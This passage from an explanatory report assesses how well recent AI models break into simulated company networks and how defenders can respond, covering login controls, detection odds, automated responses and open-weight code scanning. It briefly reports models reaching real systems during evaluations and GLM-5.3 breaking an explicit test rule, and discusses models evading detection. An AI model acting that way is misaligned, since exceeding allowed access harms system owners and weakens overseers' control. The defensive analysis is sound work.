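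Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded less often on Doing Life Advanced, perhaps because that test has extra controls. But the model also had to break in from outside, and a difference of two runs could be chance.

Zero Energy's much stronger defences stopped both models, but not the GPT-6 Astra models. AISI could find out which defences matter most by rerunning the range with one control removed at a time. That would be expensive, but more useful to a small company than another overall score, because it would show where to spend money first.

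KBY Technologies reports that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, though no login details. This made the GPT-6 results look somewhat worse for defenders than they should. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same access, its failure is stronger evidence that the controls work. The NCSC cautioned that the tests don't prove AI can reliably break into every well-protected organisation. But it thought the newest models could possibly, or even probably, break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards.

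Incidents outside the ranges are another reason to strengthen logins. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally reached real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models used basic methods, such as exposed login details. Multi-factor authentication can stop a model from logging in with only a stolen password, however capable the model is.

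### Noticing an automated attack in time

Avoiding detection may be a relative weakness of current models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded every time on two sets of short challenges, one on simulated network attacks and one on finding and exploiting flaws. It scored only 52% on evasion, almost the same as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against its fully hardened targets.

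A long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the 23 steps in Doing Life had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the chance of catching the attack before it finished would be

1 − 0.95²³ = 69%

If each step had a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm during the attack would be only 21%. Real alarms aren't independent, and a careful attacker may avoid the machines with the best monitoring, as VAPOR PANDA's agents did. Nobody watched for intruders on AISI's ranges, so the true chance per step is unknown.

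The NCSC thought attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds quickly. If GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy began at 6 pm, it would finish by 11:18 pm. The median attack would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, so staff who arrived at 9 would have about 24 minutes to read the alarm and stop the attack.

Automatic responses would be faster, but they can also do damage. According to Martin, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says attackers can clearly tell when an exploit works, whereas defenders often can't tell whether an action succeeded. Defenders also act on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can halt the business. Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, a company might let software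 disconnect one laptop but require a person's approval before it shuts down a payment system.

### Scanning code with the model attackers can download

Defenders can also run a new open-weight model on their own code to look for flaws that attackers might find with it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code repositories for vulnerabilities. Users of a hosted scanner have to trust its operator with their code and possibly with a list of the code's flaws. Organisations that can't accept this can run their own copy of the model if they can afford the hardware.

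One scan isn't enough, because a model may miss a flaw on one run and find it on the next. If it finds a particular flaw with probability q on each run, the chance that a defender misses it in n runs but an attacker finds it in m runs is

(1 − q)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − q)ᵐ]

Suppose q, the chance that one run finds a given flaw, is 20%, and the attacker makes ten runs. If the defender scans once, there is a 71% chance that the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it. Ten scans reduce that chance to about 10%, so repeated scans are worth the money. But if the code contains 20 such flaws, even ten scans would leave an average of about two that the attacker finds and the defender misses, and the attacker may need only one.

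Scanning also adds to the repair backlog. A company with few programmers would do better to start with the code it exposes to the internet and confirm each finding before moving on. It should also keep the model away from live systems, because GLM-5.3 broke an explicit rule in one of Irregular's tests.

### Whether open weights help both sides equally

Open weights help defenders most when they write their own software, employ people who can judge the findings, and control how quickly updates go out. Mozilla and Cloudflare fit that description, and both made good use of Mythos Preview. An open-weight model of similar strength would be about as useful to companies that Anthropic didn't give access to that model, at least if they have similar staff.

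A dental practice or a small factory mostly runs software that other companies wrote, so it can't repair a flaw even if a model finds one. It still benefits, possibly a lot, when a supplier uses AI to find flaws and sends out repairs automatically, but attackers can act before those repairs arrive.

Many suppliers also depend on open-source projects run by volunteers. After recent flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues that shared software needs sustained investment as well as repairs. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes the technology industry's efforts to provide some of that support. An open-weight release gives maintainers another way to find flaws, but it doesn't fund the repairs.

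Defenders may have been ahead between June and September 2026. Martin notes that software makers issued updates at record rates after the Five Eyes warning in June, but observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks by September. The absence of a visible rise is weak evidence about open weights, though, because September was only weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights release, and investigators often can't tell when attackers have used a private model.

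Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should put more effort into securing systems than into restricting models. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026), which makes securing systems urgent whether or not restrictions could also buy time. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed long neglect for much of the danger: "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (quoted in Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

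Old systems are the strongest evidence against the claim that open weights help both sides equally. A better model can find new ways to attack a machine that its manufacturer no longer supports, but there may be nobody to write an update. The owner can isolate or replace the machine, which costs money and sometimes means halting production. Until then, the NCSC advises owners to assume that attackers may already be inside any internet-facing system they can't scan, update or monitor.
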